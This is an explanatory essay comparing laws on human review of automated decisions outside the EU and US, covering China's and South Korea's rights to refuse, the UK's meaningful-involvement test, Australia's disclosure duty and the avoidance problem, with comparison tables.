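# Human Review of Automated Decisions in Law outside the European Union and the United States

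## What an automated decision is and why laws call for a human

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. Banks use them to decide on loans, employers to screen job applications, and governments to award benefits or judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Many countries have laws or official guidance that require or recommend that a human play some part in the process. The rules differ in who can invoke them, when the human gets involved, and what happens to an institution that ignores them.

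The standard example of an automated decision is the refusal of an online loan application, which the European Union's data-protection regulation also uses (Svetlichnaya, 2025, *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions*). Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her bank's website. Software compares her income and repayment record with those of past borrowers and refuses her within seconds, and no employee looks at the file. Depending on where she lives, she may be able to reject the decision because no person took part in it, or to ask the bank to review it, though a human does not always do the review. In some countries she has no claim of her own and relies on the bank's duty to supervise its software. Elsewhere there is only official advice, which the bank can disregard without being fined.

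### Where a person can come in

*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) distinguishes systems that replace a human decision from those that support one. A decision is solely automated if no human takes part in it, or if the law does not count the part a human plays. Many rights apply only to solely automated decisions. Most laws also require the decision to be consequential, meaning that it affects a person's rights, duties or important interests, as refusing a mortgage does but recommending a song does not. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compared eleven legal systems and found that most do not define an automated administrative decision. Spain is the clearest exception. Its statute covers acts that a public body performs entirely by electronic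 means, with no civil servant directly involved.

Every automated decision involves people at some stage, because they choose the training data, set the goal and maintain the system. But a loan applicant gains little from knowing that an engineer calibrated the model that refused her. The American legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concluded that the right makes sense only as a claim about timing, meaning that a person must exercise judgement after the software has classified the individual.

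Human review here means that a person re-examines a decision already made and has the power to change it. Under prior approval, a decision takes effect only once a person consents. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to use prior approval for unemployment-benefit claims. Software would draft a recommendation from hearing transcripts and documents, a human referee would sign or revise it, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy. The aim was to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. Every claimant would get a human signature, but a referee can do little more in five minutes than read the draft.

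Human oversight is the wider term, and it covers very different jobs. A person may check each case, like the Nevada referee. A person may instead watch a running system and step in when something looks wrong, so most decisions go out without anyone seeing them. Or an auditor may examine a batch of past results for high error rates or a pattern of refusals to one group, and then have the system changed. If a person checks each case, that person will see the loan applicant's file. Someone watching for exceptions will see it only if it triggers an alarm. An audit may establish months later that the model underrates people like her without anyone reopening her case.

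### Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

The most familiar argument is that a person can spot software's mistakes. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one person looked into the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. This right would supplement rules for whole systems, which were the main focus of American proposals at the time.

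A second argument appeals to dignity. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) holds that humans should make the final decision, or at least review it, in matters such as credit, employment and criminal justice, regardless of how well the software performs. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the premise that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which this comparison leaves out.

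Laws also often require reasons for a decision. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), this duty serves the person affected, but it also restrains the decision-maker, who worries about reputation, colleagues' approval and an unfavorable review. Software does not have these worries. A bank's explanation for refusing a loan may be useful to the applicant, but having to produce one does not restrain a model as it would a loan officer.

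People also want someone to blame. Austrian law requires an authorised official to sign written administrative decisions, and each decision must name the person who approved it. Yet Ferrari Zumbini reports that Austria's Constitutional Court accepts automated decisions if a specific law attributes them to the competent authority and waives the signature, as the federal tax statute does. An institution can therefore answer for a decision that no official made personally, so the desire for someone to blame is a good reason to name an authority responsible for every decision, but a weaker reason to involve a human in every case.

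Huq tested four groups of justifications, covering accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the decision process and wider social effects, and found that none supports a general right. His claim about accuracy is limited to high-volume decisions with plenty of historical data, where machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall than people. He cites a study of domestic-violence arraignments which estimated that using software instead of judges could halve a 20 per cent rate of repeat offending among released defendants, though he adds that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict individual violence. He also cites Flint, Michigan, which gave up a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes in 2018 under community pressure and went back to human choices, with a far lower hit rate.

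This argument about averages does not address Catherine Taylor's complaint. Huq answers that a flawed tool calls for a better one, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. That seems right about the remedy, but it doesn't fully explain how anyone would discover the flaw. An institution can learn that its software is wrong by having a person investigate individual complaints. Review on request also costs less than a human decision in every case, since only those who object use it.

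Cost and delay still matter. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes that some human-run agencies leave people waiting years, and he expects that many would prefer a machine to perfunctory treatment by an official. He points to eBay, where customers who have used the automated dispute tool are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. The comparison is imperfect because someone claiming a government benefit, unlike an eBay buyer, cannot go elsewhere.

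Human reviewers bring their own biases and inconsistencies, and the biases in a model often come from past human decisions in its training data. Coglianese argues that engineers can in principle correct a model mathematically. Huq is more cautious because the usual measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, so any correction involves choosing which inequality to accept. He also argues that concern for dignity may favor automation, since a hurried official who ranks a claimant, airs her failings and perhaps dislikes her may degrade her more than an impersonal program would.

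More recent criticism supports human involvement without tying it to a fixed point in the process. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on both accuracy and dignity, and proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" in place of a general right to a human inside it. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), raises the practical difficulty that the line between a human decision and an AI decision is often unclear, and that hybrid deciders will blur it further. For example, when Nevada's referee signs a draft written by software, the decision could count as either.

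### The forms a legal demand can take

The ICML paper distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed such a right. Because the list includes endorsements in ethics guidelines, it is much better evidence of how far the idea has spread than of how many people could enforce such a right. A division into five forms is more useful for comparing laws than these three rights.

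Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law contains a right to refuse, which lets the applicant reject a decision made only by software. This right does not by itself entitle the applicant to a new decision, and Svetlichnaya counts China among the countries without an explicit mechanism for contesting AI decisions.

A right to review entitles a person to have a decision looked at again, though not every law requires a human to do it. The European Commission's proposal for the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive would have let borrowers "contest" an automated credit assessment. The final text instead lets them request a review by the creditor, which must also tell them that it used automated processing.

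Under a ban, neither the authority nor the person affected can choose an automated decision. The Spanish region of Aragon forbids automated administrative acts that call for subjective judgement, and Germany allows fully automated acts only where a law permits them and the official would have no discretion.

A legal duty requires an institution to supervise its automated systems whether or not anyone complains, while guidance recommends this but does not require it. A right helps an applicant only if she knows that software refused her and finds the time to object, which bans and duties do not require of her. But if the law imposes only a duty, she depends on a regulator to act for her.

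### The European model and the branches of law

Many countries borrowed from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and some now look to the EU's AI Act as well. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, must still let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. European regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. Article 14 of the AI Act, as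 given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. It gives a loan applicant no right that she can invoke herself. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the article starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

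Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the campaign group EDRi objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that they would abandon the article's structure as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text of April 2026 kept that structure, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). It also clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even where a human could have made it. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet settled its own.

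The two articles belong to different branches of law, and the branch determines who must comply. Data-protection law applies to the handling of personal data, so it usually covers both banks and ministries. An AI statute imposes duties on a system's developers and deployers, normally according to the system's level of risk. Deployers are organisations that use a system in their own service or decisions. Sector rules govern one line of business, such as consumer credit. Administrative law binds only public authorities. In the United Kingdom, for instance, common-law fairness gives people a right to a hearing even when the decision is automated, but a private lender's customer cannot rely on it.

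Soft law is official guidance that carries no fine for ignoring it. One example is the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an early source of the idea of human oversight according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed, is a treaty that places obligations on states, not firms. Its early draft guaranteed the possibility of contesting decisions. The final version requires remedies for human-rights violations and enough information for affected people to contest a decision.

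The table below gives each country's main requirement, with the EU for comparison. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. A law can also be binding without being enforced. Ferrari Zumbini found no Chinese court case in which a citizen had sued the government over an automated administrative decision.

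| Jurisdiction | Main form of demand | Where it sits | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Prohibition with exceptions; human intervention on request; design duties for high-risk AI | GDPR, Article 22; AI Act, Article 14 | Binding; Article 14 not yet applicable |
| China | Right to refuse a solely automated decision | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Binding |
| South Korea | Right to refuse; oversight duties for high-impact AI, a legal category for AI that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | Personal Information Protection Act; AI Basic Act | Binding |
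| Brazil | Right to review, with no guarantee of a human reviewer | General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | Binding |
| United Kingdom | Right to human intervention and to contest | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Binding |
| India | Duty on certain large data users to check their software; no individual right to human review | Digital Personal Data Protection Act and its rules | Binding, with duties phased in |
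| Canada (federal) | Duty on government departments, stricter as the stakes rise | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding on departments, not on private firms |
| Singapore | Guidance on how much human involvement to build in | Model AI Governance Framework | Soft law |
| Japan | Guidance on human oversight | AI Guidelines for Business | Soft law |

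## When a decision counts as automated and serious enough

Most legal rights over automated decisions apply only if the software's part in the decision is large enough and the decision matters enough to the person. Legislators set these two thresholds differently, so a bank may owe a rejected borrower an explanation in one country and nothing in another. The table gives the operative words, in English translation for China, South Korea and Brazil.

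| Law | The software's part | The seriousness of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Articles 24 and 73 | "solely through automated decision-making methods" for the right to refuse; "automated decision-making" for an explanation | "major influence on the rights and interests of the individual" |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | "completely automated" system | "significant effect" on a right or duty, for the right to refuse |
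| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | "solely" automated | Affects the person's interests |
| United Kingdom: UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | "legal effect" or "similarly significant effect" |
| Quebec: private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | "exclusively" automated | No threshold |
| Canada (federal): Directive on Automated Decision-Making | "assists or replaces" human judgment | An administrative decision affecting rights, privileges or interests |
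| Australia: Privacy Act, Australian Privacy Principle 1 | Makes the decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it | Likely to "significantly affect the rights or interests of an individual" |

In China, South Korea, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Quebec, the main right applies only when software decides alone. Canada's directive and Australia's duty also cover software that helps a person decide.

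### How serious the decision must be

A business in Quebec must tell a customer about any decision it bases exclusively on automated processing of her personal information, even a trivial one. Brazil's law applies only if the decision affects the person's interests, and it gives credit profiles as an example. For Canadian government departments, the seriousness of a decision mainly affects how much they must do.

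The United Kingdom kept the European threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, gives the allocation of welfare benefits or housing as an example of a legal effect. It places most targeted advertising below the threshold because people's purchases rarely affect them that significantly. Separate British rules for law-enforcement bodies cover only adverse effects.

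South Korea's wording is narrower, because the decision must affect a right or a duty. In 2024 guidance, the Personal Information Protection Commission listed factors to weigh, including whether the decision concerns life, physical safety or basic rights, whether it removes a right or imposes a duty that is hard to accept, how long any restriction lasts, and whether the person can avoid or reverse the effect. A lender could argue that refusing a new loan removes no right, however much it harms the applicant, since nobody has a right to credit. That argument would be much weaker under the British phrase "similarly significant effect". South Korea's Credit Information Act reduces the problem for borrowers by giving them separate rights over automated credit evaluations, but it does not help job applicants rejected by software.

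The threshold also varies within South Korean law, depending on the right. According to Ius Laboris' *New data protection rules in South Korea* (2024), written by the Korean law firm Yulchon, people can ask for an explanation or review of an automated decision that affects their rights and obligations, but they can refuse the decision only if the effect is significant.

### Whether Chinese law defines the term

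Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which contains the right to refuse, does not define "automated decision-making", but Article 73, in the final chapter, does. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Translation*, render the definition as the use of computer programs to automatically analyse or assess a person's habits, interests, or financial, health, credit or other status, and to make decisions on that basis. China Justice Observer, a legal publication, gives the same definition. Wang, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, mistakenly writes that the law leaves the term undefined.

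Wang, however, asked only whether any national act defines automated *administrative* decisions. Wang says that none does, and Article 73's general definition does not contradict this. Chinese scholars use the phrase, but it does not appear in formal legal documents. The general definition still matters to someone dealing with a public body, because Article 33 applies the law to state organs that handle personal information.

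Article 73 describes automatic analysis followed by a decision, but does not specify that software must make the decision. Article 24 limits the right to refuse to decisions made "solely" by automated means, and that word would be redundant if every automated decision already excluded people. The term is therefore better read as including some decisions in which a person takes part. On that reading, a Chinese bank whose officers use scores must still ensure transparency and fair results, explain decisions of major influence when asked, and assess the impact of its system in advance under Article 55, even where the right to refuse does not apply.

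### One lending desk under seven laws

Suppose a lender scores every application and normally refuses anyone below a cut-off. The lender could let the software send the refusal without any employee seeing the case. It could have an officer open each case, look at the score and always sign the decision it indicates. Or the officer could read the applicant's file, treat the score as one piece of evidence, and sometimes overrule it. For this example to apply in Canada, the lender has to be a federal department, because the Canadian directive does not bind banks.

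| Law | Software alone | Officer always follows the score | Officer reads the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, right to refuse | Yes | Unclear | No |
| China, right to an explanation | Yes | Probably | Arguably |
| South Korea, right to refuse | Yes, if the effect on a right or duty is significant | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Brazil | Yes | Unclear | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No |
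| Quebec | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Canada (federal) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the score is a key factor |

The laws disagree most about whether a decision counts as automated when an officer always follows the score. The British test for meaningful human involvement is in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and has applied since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so an officer who relies only on a credit score has probably had no meaningful involvement. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

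The same Act contains a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. The signing officer has that opportunity but never uses it, so decisions made this way at an intelligence agency would fall outside the rule.

South Korea's rule has much the same effect as the general British test. Ius Laboris describes an automated decision there as a final decision made by a system without "any substantive human intervention", and a signature alone hardly counts as substantive. The statutes of China, Brazil and Quebec use the words "solely" or "exclusively" without a comparable explanation of what a human must contribute. A court could read a requirement of substantive intervention into them, but on a literal reading the officer's signature would defeat the applicant's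 claim.

Many lenders would combine these arrangements. Software might reject the weakest third of applications while officers read the rest. South Korea's statute is hard to apply here because it refers to a completely automated *system*, and a process with officers at the second stage is only partly automated. Under the Korean commission's guidance, the test applies to the individual decision instead. For example, rejecting a job applicant after an interview conducted only by AI counts as completely automated, even if people make the later hiring decisions. By the same reasoning, the law would protect a borrower whom software rejected at the first stage, but a Korean court could still give more weight to the word "system".

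### Australia's disclosure duty

Australia's duty to disclose automated decision-making in privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026. It applies to federal agencies, organisations with a turnover above A$3 million a year, and some others. They must comply if they have arranged for a computer program to use someone's personal information to make a consequential decision about them, or to contribute substantially and directly to one. Their privacy policies must then list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute.

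*Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the federal privacy regulator, treats a contribution as substantial if it is "a key factor in facilitating the human's decision making". For example, a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic-violence hotline meets the test if the score is a key factor in which call a worker answers first. The same spreadsheet would not meet it if it only worked out a caller's age from a date of birth. By this standard, a credit score that an officer always follows is a key factor. If the officer reads the whole file, the answer depends on how much the score influences her decision.

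The OAIC also sought comment on a harder case. Staff at a fictional aged-care agency use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend whether they qualify, but the staff make every final decision. The recommendation seems to meet the test, since the staff base their decisions on it. It is less clear whether a summary alone would meet the test, but it could determine the result if it left out the one fact that supported the applicant.

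The Australian threshold for seriousness covers both favourable and unfavourable decisions. A decision that is trivial for most people may be significant for a child or for someone in difficulty. OAIC treats restricted access to financial products as clearly significant. It was less sure about a fictional bookseller that charges A$100 to a customer in a wealthy postcode and A$35 to another in a rural area, and asked when such a price difference would become significant.

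The organisation that arranges for the software's use must disclose that use. A lender that hires an outside company to approve or decline applications with software therefore has this duty, while a company that only builds and hosts approval software for others does not.

Although the duty is broad, it gives the borrower very little. She gets no notice that software helped decide her case, and no right to request information about it or contest the result. She may learn from the bank's privacy policy that it uses scores in lending, but not what role a score played in her refusal. The state of Western Australia goes further. Since 1 July 2026, bodies under its own privacy law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the software, and let people ask for human intervention.

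A duty to publish may not reveal much. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 federal agencies that had statutory authority to automate decisions. Under an existing scheme for publishing official information, 17 per cent disclosed that they did so. For 74 per cent, the OAIC could not tell from public sources whether they used automation. The comparison with the new duty is imperfect because the new duty clearly covers automated decisions, whereas it was not yet clear from the existing scheme's guidelines that the scheme did.

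### The avoidance argument

A familiar objection to laws that cover only solely automated decisions is that they are easy to escape. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law protects people only when software decides alone.
2. Compliance costs the organisation something, or the law forbids the decision altogether.
3. Having a person sign off the software's output takes the decision outside the law.
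4. Employing that person costs less than complying.
5. Organisations will therefore add a nominal human, and people will lose their protection although software still decides.

The idea that organisations have such an incentive is well supported. Shoosmiths noted that before the 2025 Act took effect, the British ban on most solely automated decisions encouraged organisations to design systems that fell outside it. But it described them doing so by building in a *significant* element of human involvement. A bank that escapes the rule by having an officer study every file still gives the borrower much of what the rule was meant to provide. The objection therefore depends on whether a signature alone is enough to escape the rule.

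Human involvement in British recruitment decisions is sometimes only nominal, but the evidence does not show that employers add it to evade the law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as supporting decisions, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The legal publisher Chambers and Partners reports that employers did not realise they were making automated decisions, which means they had not designed their processes to avoid the rule. Such employers are still unlikely to offer rejected candidates the safeguards the law requires.

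One response is to require more than a signature, as the British test does. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (March 2026), applies that test. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, it would require the human to have real authority, understand the basis of the software's output, and be able to challenge or override it. A recent Austrian ruling, summarised by Shoosmiths, looked for practical signs of independence, such as training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record-keeping, and discussion of outcomes with the people affected.

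A test of substance answers the argument in principle, but it can be hard to apply. The borrower cannot see how the lending officer reached the decision. Even an auditor may struggle, because an officer who studies every file and accepts a good model's recommendations can leave the same record of approvals and refusals as one who signs without reading. The test will deter a bank only if the bank expects a regulator or court to look beyond that record.

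The EU's highest court gave another answer in December 2023, when it treated an earlier step in the process as the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency, supplied scores to banks, which decided whom to lend to. A woman whom a bank had refused wanted to know how SCHUFA had produced her score. When the data-protection regulator in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint against the agency, she challenged the rejection in a local court, which referred the question to the EU court. According to Perkin's *One Year on from Schufa and MEITY*, the EU court held that the scoring itself was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, a conclusion supported by the very close link between low scores and refusals. On this reasoning, the score is still an automated decision even if a bank officer, who always follows it, handles the application afterward.

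The ruling is useful mainly as a comparison, since it interprets EU law. It also relies on the close link between score and refusal, which would weaken if officers often overruled the scores. Perkin objects that the ruling places similar constraints on the company that produces a score and the one that uses it, without making clear which of them is liable.

A legislature can instead drop the requirement that software decide alone, as Canada's directive and Australia's duty do. A lender then can't avoid the law by adding an officer if the score still guides her decision. However, such a law also covers much ordinary office software. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) asked for a narrower definition, limited to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously or on behalf of humans", to draw attention to the critical decisions that most need human oversight. That change would have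 brought back the avoidance problem, because a bank could argue that a score was not autonomous if an officer worked alongside it. The regulator kept the wider view, and OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) refers to programs that "make or inform decisions".

Even a wide definition leaves room for argument. An Australian bank that wants to disclose less can claim that its score was background information rather than a key factor. It has little reason to do so, because the duty requires only a few lines in a privacy policy. If Australia attached a right to human review to the same definition, banks would have a much stronger incentive to play down the score.

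The remaining reply is to make compliance cheaper. The 2025 Act lifted the British ban for most decisions, a change that Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations still have some incentive to keep a human in the process, because the safeguards, including human intervention on request, apply only to solely automated decisions. An organisation can save money by adding a person if it persuades the regulator that the involvement is meaningful. Shoosmiths therefore slightly overstates the change when it concludes that public bodies carrying out public tasks will no longer have the old incentive. The reform also has a disadvantage for borrowers, because a lender that kept an officer reading files only to satisfy the old rule can now remove her. The old restrictions largely survive for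 sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, and Shoosmiths suggests that organisations using such data may still find it safest to involve a human meaningfully before the decision.

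## China's and South Korea's right to refuse a machine's decision

China and South Korea each let people refuse consequential decisions made by software alone. Korean law specifies what the company must do after a refusal, while Chinese law does not. However, Korean law withholds the right from many people who have a contract with the company or have consented to its use of their data.

### Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law

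Article 24 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021, English text) has three paragraphs, and only the last contains the right to refuse. The first requires any handler that uses personal information for automated decisions, even trivial ones, to keep its decision-making transparent and its results fair. It also bars the handler from treating people unreasonably differently in prices or other terms of trade. An online shop could breach this rule by charging a regular customer more than a newcomer for the same item without good reason. The duty applies whether or not the customer complains.

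The second paragraph deals with marketing. A handler that uses automated decisions to send people information or advertisements must also offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. A customer who opts out sees general advertisements or none.

Under the third paragraph, a person can ask the handler to explain an automated decision that significantly affects her rights and interests. She can also refuse to let the handler make such a decision by automated means alone. Wang Menglu (2024) notes in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* that the law does not specify how detailed an explanation must be. A lender might list the kinds of data it used without saying which lowered the applicant's score.

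Translations of the Chinese law differ on what a person may refuse. Prighter, a privacy-compliance company, translates it as a right to reject "the decision made", which suggests that the person must wait for the result. China Justice Observer translates it as a right to refuse "the making of decisions". Under that wording, a job applicant could insist on a human before the employer's software screens her.

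The larger gap is that Article 24 does not specify what the handler must do after a person refuses a decision. The handler could pass the case to an employee, cancel the decision and do nothing more, or end its dealings with the person. As Wang Menglu points out, the article lacks the GDPR's safeguards, such as human intervention. The value of refusal alone therefore depends on the kind of decision. Someone whose account was closed by software regains it if the decision is cancelled, but a rejected loan applicant still has no loan.

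Article 16 is unlikely to help a borrower who objects to an automated decision. It forbids a handler to withhold a product or service because someone has refused or withdrawn consent to the use of her data, but objecting to an automated decision is different from withdrawing consent. The article also makes an exception where the data is necessary to provide the service, and a lender could usually claim that it is.

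The Chinese right is broader than the European one in one respect, because it has no exceptions for consent, contract or legal authorisation. A customer who agreed to automated decisions in the small print can still refuse one later. Under the wording of Article 24, a company may make solely automated decisions with a significant impact until someone refuses, so the compliance burden depends on how many people do. Wang Menglu, however, treats the article almost as a ban, concluding that companies cannot justify such decisions by consent, contract or legal authorisation, and warns of a heavy burden.

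### Other Chinese duties and the reach to state bodies

A company in China must keep the records of its advance impact assessment for at least three years, according to Baker McKenzie's guide *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. The assessment may catch a faulty model before it rejects anyone, but it gives people no right they can invoke if the model later rejects them. Since 1 October 2025, a national standard has added security requirements for algorithms and decision-making, with special requirements for settings such as education, according to MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025).

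The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the algorithm recommendation rules of 2022 with three other departments. The rules cover video feeds and search results as well as "scheduling decision-making", which would include the way a delivery platform assigns orders. Providers must disclose the basic principles, purposes and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. They must also give an explanation when an algorithm has a significant impact on users' rights and interests, and they have additional duties to users who are workers, consumers, minors or older people.

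The rules also require providers to offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or a way to stop the service. Someone who dislikes her video feed can easily use these options, but a delivery rider who switched off the algorithm that assigns orders would presumably have no work.

Article 24 should also apply to public authorities. The law covers state organs except where its section on them contains a special rule, and Xixin Wang (2026), in *China*, finds no such rule on automated decisions. A benefits claimant should therefore have the same rights as a bank customer to an explanation and to refuse the decision.

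An episode in Henan province in 2022 gives reason to doubt how well the law protects people against the state, though it is a poor test of the right to refuse. The local government used the COVID-19 health-code system, which showed a person's supposed infection risk as a colour, to turn codes red for people planning to protest over a banking fraud. A red code restricted their movement. After a public outcry, only a few low-ranking officials were demoted, which in Xixin Wang's view made the law look almost powerless against the state. The decisions were not solely automated, because officials had changed the codes deliberately, but a person whose phone showed red could not have known that.

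### South Korea's Article 37-2, paragraph by paragraph

South Korea added Article 37-2 to its Personal Information Protection Act in 2023, and the article took effect in March 2024. An enforcement decree, which is binding secondary legislation, sets out the procedural details.

Paragraph 1 contains the right to refuse. In the translation in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, a person may object to a decision by a completely automated system if it significantly affects her right or duty. Two exceptions narrow this right considerably.

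South Korea's Article 37-2 excludes automatic dispositions, which are formal acts that a public authority performs by fully automated means under Article 20 of the Framework Act on Administration. Because this exclusion is part of the article's definition of "automated decision", it removes the rights to an explanation and to disclosure as well as the right to refuse. Someone who receives an automatic disposition has to rely on administrative law instead. China's Article 24 does not distinguish between public authorities and businesses.

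Under the other exception, a person cannot refuse a decision if the company's legal basis for using her data is her consent, a statutory provision or obligation, or a contract with her. This exception appears only in paragraph 1, so she can still ask for an explanation.

Paragraph 2 lets a person ask for an explanation and other measures. The *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act*, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, requires the explanation to be concise and meaningful. The controller must give the result, the main types of personal information used, the main criteria (including how that information affected the result), and the procedure. If the decision has no significant effect on the person's rights or duties, general information about the system is enough.

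The decree adds a form of review in which the person can submit an opinion or further information. The controller must consider whether to take it into account and tell her the outcome. The decree does not require a human to carry out this review. If an employer's software had missed an applicant's qualification, the employer could enter the qualification and run the same software again.

Unlike the Chinese law, paragraph 3 of the South Korean provision sets out what the controller must do when a person refuses a decision. The controller must stop applying the decision or take necessary measures, such as processing the case again with human involvement, unless it has a compelling reason not to. The decree reduces this to two options, which are to stop applying the decision or to reprocess the case with human involvement, and the controller must notify the person of the result.

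The decree requires "any of the following measures", which seems to let the controller choose. An employer could argue that it has complied once it stops applying a software rejection, even if it never considers the applicant again. Chambers' *Concretizing Rights of Data Subjects in the AI Era*, an article by the Korean law firm Lee & Ko, instead describes human reprocessing as mandatory if the person requests it. That reading is better for people seeking a job or a service, who gain little if the controller only stops applying the rejection.

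A controller has 30 days to respond and can extend this twice, by up to 30 days each time, if it has a justifiable ground. It may decline a request that risks unfairly harming another person's life, body, property or other interests, but it must give its reasons in writing and offer a way to object. The decree's articles on automated decisions do not suspend the decision during this time, so a person could be subject to it for 90 days before learning whether a human will review it.

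Paragraph 4 requires a company to disclose in advance, normally on its website, that it makes automated decisions, what they are for and whom they affect. The company must also describe the main types of data it uses and how they relate to the decisions, the factors and procedures involved, any use of sensitive data or data about children under 14, and how to refuse a decision or ask for an explanation. Making a request must be no harder than providing the data was, so a company that collects applications online should accept refusals online too. These rules help people who read the website, but the decree does not require a notice with each decision telling the person that software made it.

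**Paragraph 5** leaves further procedure to the decree, which in turn lets the Personal Information Protection Commission settle remaining details by public notice.

Baker McKenzie explains that when a company evaluates someone's credit by computer without involving its employees, Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act takes precedence over Article 37-2. Article 36-2 lets the borrower ask for an explanation, submit information in her favour, and request correction or recalculation. Recalculation is useful when the data were wrong, but it does less for a borrower whose data are accurate and whose circumstances the model handles badly, because a new calculation may give the same answer.

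### Refusal compared with prohibition

A prohibition requires the organisation to find an exception or put a human into the process before it automates a decision, whereas a right to refuse lets it automate decisions until the person affected objects.

A rule's wording does not always show whether individuals must invoke it or whether it binds controllers automatically. Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own data-protection law, words its rule as an individual's right. However, ADGM's guidance, *Data subject rights* (2025), explains that the individual "does not need to actively exercise this right" because it is really an obligation on controllers. The EU's 1995 data-protection directive, which preceded the GDPR, was similarly ambiguous. According to *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), some member states read it as a strict prohibition and others as a right to challenge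 a decision and ask for human involvement.

Chinese and Korean courts have less room to read their laws as prohibitions. China's Article 24 gives people a right to "refuse", which they have to exercise, and the Korean duty to stop applying a decision arises only once a person has refused it. Baker McKenzie obscures this difference by using the European phrase, describing the Chinese rule as a right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision.

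A right to refuse does not help people who do not object, including workers and customers who depend on the company and do not want to be seen as troublesome. South Korea's National Assembly Research Service counted 36,224 requests to credit bureaus for explanations between 2018 and mid-2022, fewer than one for every hundred credit-score inquiries. Many of the people who checked their scores were presumably content with them, so this figure does not measure unmet need, but such a low rate makes it unlikely that requests alone would reveal most mistakes. South Korea's AI Basic Act partly makes up for this with oversight duties that apply even when nobody complains.

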